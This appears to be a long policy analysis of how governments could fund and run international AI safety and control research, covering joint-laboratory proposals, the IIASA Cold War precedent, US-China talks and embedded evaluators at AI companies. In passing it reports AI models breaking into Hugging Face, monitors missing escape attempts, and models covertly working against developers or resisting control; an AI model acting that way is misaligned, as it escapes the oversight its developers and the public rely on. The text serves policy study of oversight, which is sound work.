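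Forethought only tentatively prefers this plan to the alternatives. Compared with an American government project, it would put more checks on any one country but involve more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. Compared with regulated private companies, it would reduce racing but might concentrate power and slow innovation. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but much harder to set up.

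### Pooling researchers

One argument for a joint laboratory is that researchers make faster progress together. Brundage points out that the best safety researcher and the best security engineer now each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. A famous laboratory with plenty of compute might also attract people who would not otherwise work on safety.

A single laboratory might, however, take safety staff away from the companies where the danger arises. Ho and colleagues suspect that safety researchers work best near the people building the models, and companies also need their own safety experts. They propose letting company researchers hold posts at both the company and the laboratory. That would work for a few dozen people, but a company could hardly share half its safety team. The laboratory could also recruit elsewhere. The Alignment Project turned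 down more than 700 grant applications, and some of those applicants could presumably do good work if they had compute and access to models. Under MAGIC, the staffing problem would largely disappear because the laboratory would also do the frontier development.

Hausenloy and colleagues raise a harder objection to their own plan, which is that nobody knows which approach to safety will succeed, and independent groups are likely to try a wider range of ideas than one central laboratory. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make security and control more difficult.

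### Separating safety from capability

Sharing a safety laboratory would be harder for governments because its results could also make AI more powerful. In an example from Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC's researchers learn to get the same ability out of a smaller model, which is easier to understand and limit. This would be a safety gain for them, but anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make those far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, so a government might pay for results it was not allowed to see.

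Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more optimistic about sharing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, they argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share a solution to alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

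A permissive action link makes a nuclear weapon harder to misuse without making it more destructive. Some control research is similar, such as a method for measuring how often a monitor misses an escape, but training agents to be more reliable also makes them more capable. The premise that safety research can be separated from capability research therefore holds for only part of the field. A joint laboratory would do well to classify its projects before starting them, when members have less to disagree about.

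### One secure site

A single laboratory would give thieves fewer places to attack. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of having a model stolen in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. For a single laboratory with the same protection as one of those companies, the chance would be 10%, and a laboratory backed by several governments could probably afford better protection.

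But one theft from that laboratory could expose the best work of all five companies, and foreign spies could concentrate on one target. Brundage would divide the laboratory's secrets so that a single leaker knew only some of them, though he admits that too much division could make outsiders distrust the laboratory. The AI Safety Project would have a similar problem if it kept copies of several companies' models in one building. Sending its researchers to each company's secure site would be safer, even if that meant less independence.

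A laboratory that built advanced AI could also concentrate power dangerously. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if AI then improved quickly enough. Brundage answers that people can put a technology in one place without giving one group power over it, as CERN's members do. He wants the riskiest decisions to require approval from more people, and suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in any company or country.

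Rules like these work only while the host country respects them. Dividing the weights gives stronger protection, because a host that seized the data centre would still lack its partners' pieces. But the laboratory must unlock a model to run it, and the host could try to seize the model then. The AI Safety Project would avoid most of this danger because it would not control a superintelligent system.

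### Why states might join

Brundage would start with small steps. One company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its contribution to 3%. Countries could also make pledges that take effect only when enough others have made them. Such pledges suit the public-good problem well because, if a project needs four countries to be worthwhile, a pledge that binds only once four have signed protects each country from paying for a project that too few have joined.

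The United States has the most to give up. Forethought lists what it could get in return, including help with the costs, foreign talent and first claim on advanced chips. Partner countries could also put pressure on the United States, for example by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them. Countries that did not join but stopped training frontier models would receive shares in the project, cheap access to its AI and promises to respect their sovereignty.

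Forethought admits that many of the threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. Recent events give some reason to doubt this. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already share sensitive information, yet even Britain's AI institute briefly lost early access to new American models in September, and letting an ally test a model concedes much less than sharing control of it.

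Rendall and colleagues compare plans for an international AI monopoly with the attempts after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control, and see some of the same obstacles. The best known attempt, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. Brundage accepts that his plan might fail in the same way but sees two differences. AI began in private companies rather than as a military project, and the supply chain for advanced chips is much easier to control. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes one of the essential machines.

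Even so, Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed where plans for a monopoly fail. It would improve the chances that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it. This is a good argument for the AI Safety Project, which would ask states to share much less than the other designs. The project would still need the consent of the companies that own the models.

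### Inspectors before scientists

Some campaigners for red lines want governments to agree on prohibitions first and then set up an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance, rather than start with a laboratory. They believe that AI safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research will not fix. They also doubt that a laboratory would achieve much, because a new one would build models well behind the companies' best, and persuading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to merge would be far harder than creating an agency.

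The doubt about laboratories is a serious problem for MAGIC and for Brundage's plan, but not for the AI Safety Project, which would neither compete with the companies nor absorb them. The campaigners' argument about enforcement is stronger, since existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents.

Ho and colleagues describe several levels of inspection. Companies or states might report on themselves, an agency might check whether each state had adopted good rules, or inspectors might visit large data centres. Countries could refuse to import AI from states that failed these checks, much as they can refuse flights from countries without the right aviation certificate. It would be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive inspections.

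Whether inspectors can come first depends on what they have to check. Governments can limit the size of training runs without knowing how to align a model, and inspectors could check compliance largely by tracking chips and inspecting them on site. But inspectors could not enforce a rule that models must not resist human control until control researchers had found a reliable way to measure such resistance.

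### A halt that restricts research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement that would rely mainly on limits of the first kind. The United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The team estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

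Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as MAGIC's, and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

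The agreement would also ban some research, mainly on better methods of building general AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think the limits on chips would fail without it. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what had taken nearly 3,900, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers. Sudden advances are another danger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced roughly two years' worth of progress at once, and a completely new approach might need very few chips.

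Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. The team believes this is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It acknowledges serious drawbacks, namely that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. The team accepts these because it thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who put that risk much lower might reasonably reject the ban, though the team argues that even a 10% chance would justify the halt.

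Supporters of a shorter pause hope that AI systems will soon do most alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the hardest problems, or might not be under control. These doubts seem reasonable, but they don't show that the pause must last decades, and the researchers concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

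The agreement would last until the dangers had receded. Possible conditions for ending the halt include years of proven success in alignment research and a globally monitored project to develop AI, which seems similar to MAGIC. In the meantime, researchers could study existing models but could not find out whether their methods worked on more capable ones. Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted alignment research from forbidden work on better AI, even though the same experiment can contribute to both.

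## Research shared between rivals: IIASA, and the United States and China today

Joint research can begin with much less trust than a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, which would require both countries to open their data centres to inspectors. American and Soviet scientists worked together at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, through most of the last two decades of the Cold War. Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study large, complicated systems, such as a country's energy supply.

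### Academies in place of governments

President Lyndon Johnson backed the idea in 1966. According to McDonald's *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998), Johnson's advisers hoped that contact with the West would soften the Soviet bloc, or at least make its break-up safer. McDonald worked at the institute and relied mainly on American documents, but he records the institute's failures as well as its successes. Johnson sent McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, to consult other governments. In his report on the first trip, Bundy left out the political aim and argued for the research on its merits, since capitalist and communist countries alike had to run hospitals, clean up rivers and keep traffic moving.

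Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the premier's son-in-law. Gvishiani wanted East Germany to take part, but the United States did not recognise it as a state. The negotiators therefore had academies and similar organisations join instead of governments. The American member was the National Academy of Sciences, a nongovernmental body that got the money from a government agency. Howard Raiffa, the first director, later said the meaning of "nongovernmental" was "not very clear", because governments were going to pay (IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*).

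The nongovernmental label was partly a fiction, but it had practical effects. France wanted to host the institute but could offer tax privileges only under a treaty between governments. Neither the United States nor West Germany would sign a treaty that involved East Germany, which helped Austria become the host instead. In Moscow, the nongovernmental form kept the foreign ministry largely out of the talks and gave Gvishiani more freedom. Twelve organisations founded IIASA in October 1972, six years after Johnson took up the idea.

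The founders balanced the two sides. The director was American and the council chairman was Soviet. The voting rule they negotiated required three-quarters of the founding members, or nine of the twelve, to support a decision. Seven members came from the West and Japan and five from the Soviet bloc, so neither side could outvote the other. In practice, the council reached nearly all its decisions by consensus.

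The United States and the Soviet Union each paid a third of IIASA's planned $3 million budget, and the other ten members split the remaining third, at about $100,000 each. The founders considered basing contributions on national income, as CERN does, but even East Germany and Poland, which expected to pay less under that system, preferred the simpler formula. The superpowers' equal shares also made it easier for them to have equal influence.

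### Nothing worth stealing

The founders agreed early to stick to peaceful subjects and avoid strategic ones. The institute did no confidential research, so there were no secrets for a spy to find. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. He tolerated staff who probably had ties to intelligence agencies, which dismayed American officials. McDonald thinks the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly there to watch their own countrymen.

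Raiffa chose long-range problems because governments were less likely to interfere with them. He also set up a group on mathematical methods, where researchers could take refuge if governments did interfere. In 1974 he proposed a summer study related to the negotiations on the law of the sea, but the council rejected it as too political. The Soviet bloc and Japan wanted to approve publications in advance, but settled for a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own.

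In its own history, IIASA credits its researchers with better ways to manage a forest pest in Canada, an energy model that has helped more than a hundred countries, and work that has helped Europe to reduce air pollution since the 1990s. IIASA would naturally pick its best results for an anniversary, but McDonald reports that outside reviewers also found good projects among weaker ones. In one example of cooperation, the American demographer James Vaupel and the Soviet mathematician Anatoli Yashin met at the institute in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together there.

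McDonald found little evidence that the mutual understanding scientists gained at IIASA systematically reached policymakers in any member country. Joint research on AI may not bring governments closer either, but it could still produce useful methods.

IIASA's success is encouraging for research on AI control that needs no secrets, such as theory or experiments on models that anyone can download. It is much weaker evidence that rivals can share sensitive work, which the founders took care to avoid. Someone who knew everything about a frontier model might be able to copy it, whereas a Soviet scientist's knowledge of Canadian forests posed no threat to the United States.

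### How IIASA survived without the White House

In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to end American funding for IIASA, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money for a year. The administration then tried again, adding national security to its reasons. In March 1982 the president's science adviser confirmed the decision and also cited martial law in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of that year.

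Because the American member was an academy, another academy could replace it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences joined on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year, 57% of what it owed. The Soviet side paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before.

The Soviet Union had nearly left too. Its senior officials had decided to withdraw, but Gvishiani won over his new boss, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. Britain's Royal Society left, and no other British body could find the money to replace it. From the middle of the decade, the US government was willing to pay for individual projects, but each proposal took more than a year to review, partly because of security checks. Full American support returned only around 1990, when the Cold War was ending and President George Bush wanted more research on climate change.

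IIASA therefore survived, but it had less money and had lost an important member. McDonald thinks it would have been much less likely to survive if the United States and the Soviet Union had been its only members. Washington's month-long block on AISI's early testing suggests that the same could be true of a joint programme on AI control.

### Hinton's case for sharing

IIASA's founders avoided dangerous subjects, but Geoffrey Hinton argues that rivals can share research on a very dangerous one, how to keep AI from taking control away from people. He made this argument at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. His first premise is that no country wants AI to take over, however much countries compete over it. According to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*, he told Chinese media that "one core consensus can bring all nations together".

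Hinton's second premise is that countries can share techniques for training a benevolent AI without helping a rival build more capable AI. He said these techniques "may be moderately independent of the techniques required to make AI smarter" (Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025)). He wanted each country to do its own research and share the results with everyone (Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*).

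The first premise is sound, but governments can agree that a loss of control would be terrible and still disagree about sharing. Suppose a government rates the harm from its rival losing control of an AI at 100, and the harm from falling behind that rival at 20. Sharing a safety method would cut the chance that the rival loses control from 10% to 6%, but raise the chance of falling behind from 50% to 60%. On average the government gains 4 and loses 2, so it should share. If it thinks the method would cut the chance that the rival loses control only from 2% to 1%, with the same increased risk of falling behind, it gains 1 and loses 2, so it should keep the method to itself.

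The size of the risk therefore matters as much as the shared interest. In September 2026, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A government that dismisses those fears has little reason to accept Hinton's bargain. Better evidence about the risk might change its mind, and providing that evidence is one way assessment bodies could lead to joint research.

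Hinton's second premise is harder to judge because nobody yet has the technique he describes, and he qualified it with "may" and "moderately". One established safety technique does not fit the premise well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce more like the best-rated ones. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this makes models more useful as well as safer.

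In August 2025 Hinton suggested that companies give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people (Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). If a company did this by changing how it trains a model, explaining the method might reveal a good deal about the rest of its training. A separate monitor that checks what a model does would be easier to share. Permissive action links support this distinction, since according to Bucknall and colleagues the early ones were simple enough to describe to the Soviet Union without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

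Hinton's arrangement of separate research and shared results avoids many of the risks of a joint laboratory, because countries don't have to let foreign scientists into their laboratories. Other countries would still have to check the results. They could repeat an experiment on an open model, but a claim about a closed one would be much harder to test.

### Safer and riskier subjects

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on safety research could go wrong. It could:

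- advance dangerous abilities everywhere;
- help a rival to catch up;
- expose secrets, including ones that have nothing to do with AI;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess four kinds of work against these risks. They think rivals can share verification and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not rule out cooperation on any of the four.

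| Kind of work | Example | One important risk | A way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | confirming how much compute a company used | a hidden flaw lets a partner cheat | develop the tools in the open and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | agreeing what counts as an AI incident | a country shapes the standard to suit itself | write down only what both sides already know |
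| Infrastructure | sharing a cluster of chips | a partner uses it to build something harmful | put safeguards on its use |
| Evaluations | testing for dangerous abilities | test methods improve a rival's models | test less sensitive qualities, such as bias |

Confirming the compute used in a training run is one of the safer examples. Suppose a Chinese company declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days, with each chip averaging 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If tamper-proof records on the chips confirm this figure, American officials learn that the company told the truth without learning how it designed the model. If the company had secretly used 20,000 chips, the records would show twice the declared total.

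There is still a risk that an inspector visiting the data centre would also learn about its hardware and security. Such a tool would mainly be useful for the kind of agreed slowdown that AI company staff wrote about in July.

Sharing ways to draw out a model's full ability is riskier. Suppose an American institute finds instructions that raise a model's success at breaking into computer networks from 20% to 50%. Chinese testers could use them to find out how dangerous their own models are, but Chinese hackers could use them too. Some developers have already reused a harmless instruction from research, building "think step by step" into their products after researchers found that it improved a model's performance on many tasks.

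If the institutes shared their scores but kept the instructions secret, the scores would be hard to compare, as the first joint test by government AI institutes showed. Rival institutes could instead compare methods on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, and test for dangerous abilities separately.

Research on monitors is more promising. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals can evaluate systems for controlling and supervising AI without the risks of evaluating the models themselves. In a joint test on an open model, American and Chinese teams could compare how many escape attempts a monitor caught. They might want to keep the details of any missed attempts private, because an attacker could copy those attempts.

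The ranking has two limits. Bucknall and colleagues judge how risky each kind of work is but leave its benefits for others to study, so a government could follow their advice and share work that hardly matters. Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, also works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. He therefore starts with some sympathy for cooperation, though the paper openly discusses what could go wrong.

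Much of this cooperation already happens without governments. Since 2017, American AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most have no foreign co-author.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 19 November Trump met Xi Jinping, China's president, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global AI rules, as he had at the UN in September, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi may well be sincere, but he also has less to lose from global rules, since American companies build most of the leading models.

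China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, at the Shanghai conference where Hinton spoke. Its main purpose would be governance, so Trump's objection would presumably apply to it too.

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

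Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Bucknall and colleagues rank such practices among the safer things to share. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

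The incident channel still lacks public rules. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, an American official could have called it a serious incident or a private matter between two companies. Unless they agree on a definition of a serious incident, both governments will be tempted to keep quiet about embarrassing cases. Writing that definition would be a modest first project for researchers from the two countries.

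After Shenzhen, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which concerned nuclear weapons. But it is Bessent's account of a conversation, and he did not explain how either side would check that the other was complying. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that Trump otherwise had few concrete gains to show from the meeting.

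Neither the September agreement nor Bessent's plans for the dialogue included joint research. Export controls could make such research harder to arrange. An American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met. It also covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A joint programme might need an exemption to give Chinese scientists time on these chips.

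IIASA's founders faced a similar problem in 1970, when Soviet negotiators hinted that the institute might need an exemption from an American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint and the Soviets did not pursue it. Experiments on frontier models depend much more on scarce chips than the institute's work did.

In October, China published draft export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese team could therefore share a published method for monitoring agents, but might need permission to send an unpublished one to American colleagues if it fell under a listed technology. The draft fits Hinton's arrangement, in which each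 country does its own research and publishes the results, better than it fits a shared laboratory.

The official dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. IIASA kept an American member through the 1980s because a private academy was willing to pay when the White House was not. If either president ended the present dialogue, no academy could take his government's place, and the two countries' scientists would have to rely on their own meetings and joint papers.

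## What a credible programme would require

The table compares the existing bodies and two of the proposals. The times run from the first proposal to the first research result, or between the closest available dates.

| Body | Job | Members | Yearly money | Access to frontier models | Publication | Time to first result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | carries out research | 25 states | 1.23 billion francs | not needed | must publish | 9 years |
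| ITER | carries out research | the EU and 6 countries | unknown, mostly components | not needed | members share what they learn | 49 years, if research starts in 2034 |
| IIASA | carries out research | 12 academies and similar bodies at founding | $3 million at founding | not needed | no secret work | 6 years to founding |
| World Climate Research Programme and IPCC | coordinate and assess research | national agencies; 195 governments | small secretariats | not needed | open results; governments approve the IPCC's summary | 2 years from the IPCC's founding to its first report |
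| UN scientific panel | assesses research | 40 experts | donations and existing UN funds | none | no government approval | about 2 years |
| Government testing network | coordinates tests | 9 countries and the European Commission | no common budget | none as a network | joint results public | about 1 year |
| Alignment Project | funds research | 16 public and private funders | £27 million in total | none guaranteed | researchers publish | none listed after 17 months |
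| RAISE | funds research | the EU | €107 million for the pilot | none guaranteed | researchers publish | over 1 year to launch |
| AI Safety Project (proposal) | carries out research | governments, companies, civil society | not set | by agreement with companies | safety findings public | not founded |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory (proposal) | carries out and funds research | EU and nearby countries, Canada | €10–12 billion | its own models | whatever is safe to publish | not founded |

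The bodies that do their own research took longest to start, because governments first had to agree on a site, a legal form and shares of the cost. The quicker ones avoided some of these negotiations. The UN panel needs no laboratory, and the testing network needs no common budget because each institute pays its own staff. Budget size hardly explains the difference, since IIASA cost very little and still took six years to found.

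None of the existing bodies has a guaranteed right to study a frontier model. Those in the table cannot make binding rules for AI companies either, so they depend on others to act on their findings.

A programme on AI control would have to fill both gaps. Outsiders could check most of the conditions below from its founding documents and the rest within two years of its opening.

### A mandate for new research

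The founding text has to let the programme choose research questions and pay for experiments. The UN panel could not test even one monitor, however much money it had, because the General Assembly limited it to reviewing existing research.

A control programme could not fix its experiments in advance as CERN's founders did, so its mandate should name lasting problems and leave the methods to the researchers. The mandate is flexible enough if the director can drop one line of work and start another within three months without asking the members. It should also reserve a minimum share of spending for control research, because control would compete with applications and hardware for the same money in the laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations.

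### Access, and the evaluators inside companies

Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, considers that too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger during that time depends partly on the company's own monitors and procedures.

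Companies have shown that they can give more access when they want to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. In September Dario Amodei went further and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

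Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the work had begun. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can, however, require them to remove some sensitive information.

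In METR's separate study of the speed of Anthropic's research, which ran from August to October, Anthropic used such a right to remove most of the key evidence, though METR was free to disclose the removal. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That kind of check would show whether a company came close to the one-third share for safety that Chinese and Western scientists asked for in 2023.

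OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo has six people there for four months. They may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

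*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by Transluce of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about it. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

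Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

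These schemes are a real advance, and no law required the companies to start them. But an international programme could not rely on them, because each company chooses its visitors, sets their terms and can decline to renew their access. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A programme would need contracts or laws that guarantee access for several years to unreleased models from several developers, with an outside party to settle disputes. Researchers would have to keep that access even after publishing results that damage a developer.

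### Compute and the yearly bill

Suppose the programme employs 300 researchers at $400,000 each, including pensions and taxes, and rents 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour all year round. The researchers cost $120 million and the chips $219 million, for a total of $339 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Assumption | Researchers | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
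| Base case | 120 | 219 | 339 |
| 2,000 chips | 120 | 44 | 164 |
| 50,000 chips | 120 | 1,095 | 1,215 |
| Chips at $5 an hour | 120 | 438 | 558 |
| Researchers at $1 million each | 300 | 219 | 519 |

The rental price is the least certain assumption, because it moves with demand and newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. The cost of buying chips provides a rough check. The Centre for Future Generations put the cost of equipping a European AI factory at about €40,000 per chip, including the connections, so 10,000 chips would cost €400 million, or €80 million a year if they last five years. Electricity might add $15–20 million a year, at two kilowatts per chip and ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Owning the chips would cost about half as much as renting them, not counting the building and the engineers to run it. Renting is still the better way to start, since the programme could begin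 immediately and switch to newer chips.

Researchers could do a great deal of work on models that anyone can download with 2,000 chips. They would need roughly 50,000 only to train large models of their own, which few control experiments require. Governments could also lend chips. For example, 5% of the capacity of the EU's planned gigafactories would cover the base case at least twice over.

The base case comes to less than a quarter of what CERN collects each year and under 3% of the yearly cost of the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, but about nine times the Alignment Project's entire fund. It leaves out security, administration and grants to other institutions. Adding a third for these would bring it to about $450 million, or $45 million each for ten equal members, which rich countries could afford but Kenya could not.

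Companies already provide some compute. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's, and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. This is convenient for closed models, which have to run on machines the company trusts, but it lets the company decide how much testing takes place. The programme should be able to give its researchers 1,000 chips for a week, at a cost of $420,000, without asking any developer.

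### Money that lasts

When the White House stopped funding IIASA, the private academy that took over the payments raised only 57% of what it owed in its first year. If the American share was still about a third, the institute lost about 14% of its income, which it could survive. A programme that relied on one country for 60% of its income probably could not survive the same shortfall in that country's payments.

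Members should commit money for at least five years and give two years' notice before leaving, and no member should pay more than a quarter of the budget. The programme could hold a reserve equal to its largest member's yearly share, which is about $85 million in the base case. The Alignment Project has had one funding round, with no sign of a second, so it would not meet this condition.

A flat budget would cover less of the needed research each year. If the compute that researchers need doubles every year while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30%, the chip bill rises by 40% a year, from $219 million to about $600 million in three years. Members would have to agree in advance how contributions will rise, or decide which experiments to give up.

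### Independence from companies and governments

The UN panel's dispute over conflicts of interest concerned donors, but evaluators inside companies have closer ties. During METR's study of Anthropic, a team member discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion.

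In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the industry socially. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

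Gyges is right that METR can't do a regulator's job, but his standard of independence would be hard to apply to a research programme. The field is small, and most people who understand frontier models have worked or lived with people who build them. The programme could publish its researchers' interests and bar them from joining a company for a year after assessing it. It should also refuse money from a company for any study of that company's models, as METR already does for its work at Anthropic.

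Governments can interfere too. CERN's convention forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, and a control programme could copy that rule. But the rule would not have helped AISI in September, when the White House made its request to the companies rather than to the institute. The programme's founding agreement would also have to forbid members from blocking access for one another's researchers, and the United States might refuse to accept such a clause.

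### What to publish and what to protect

The programme should publish its results by default, with a short list of exceptions that members agree on before the first result arrives. Likely exceptions are model weights, working attack methods, tests that must stay private and companies' trade secrets. A company could ask the programme to remove such information but not to change a conclusion. The programme would declare every removal and send the full version to a named authority in each member country that has agreed to protect it.

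*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when attackers could use the weakness. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days, and a similar limit would stop a company from delaying a finding indefinitely.

How much security the programme needs depends mostly on whether it keeps copies of closed models. Brundage wants his "CERN for AI" to reach the highest of the research organisation RAND's five levels of protection for weights before it pools anything. Chips have features that hide data even from the machine's owner, but in late 2024 he found them impractical for full-sized frontier models. A new programme could avoid much of this problem by leaving the weights with the companies and sending its researchers there.

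An international body should hold no closed models that testers could steal if they broke in, but it would still hold private tests and details of unpublished weaknesses. Brundage suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly attack his project's defences to test them, though he worries about the project falling under the control of security services. An international body could use testers from at least two member countries.

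### Staff on competitive terms

No public body can match the largest offers in the industry, but the programme doesn't have to win every recruit. It should track how many candidates with an offer from a frontier company choose the programme instead. If a third do, its terms are probably good enough, but if almost none do, it is mostly hiring people the companies didn't want.

Access to AI companies may matter more than the number of researchers. METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The team interviewed around 15 employees and produced one of the year's most important findings about AI. A programme with 300 researchers could place teams of 20 in five companies and still have 200 people for other work.

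### From findings to regulators

In November METR published a second finding about Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had no power to make anyone act on this view.

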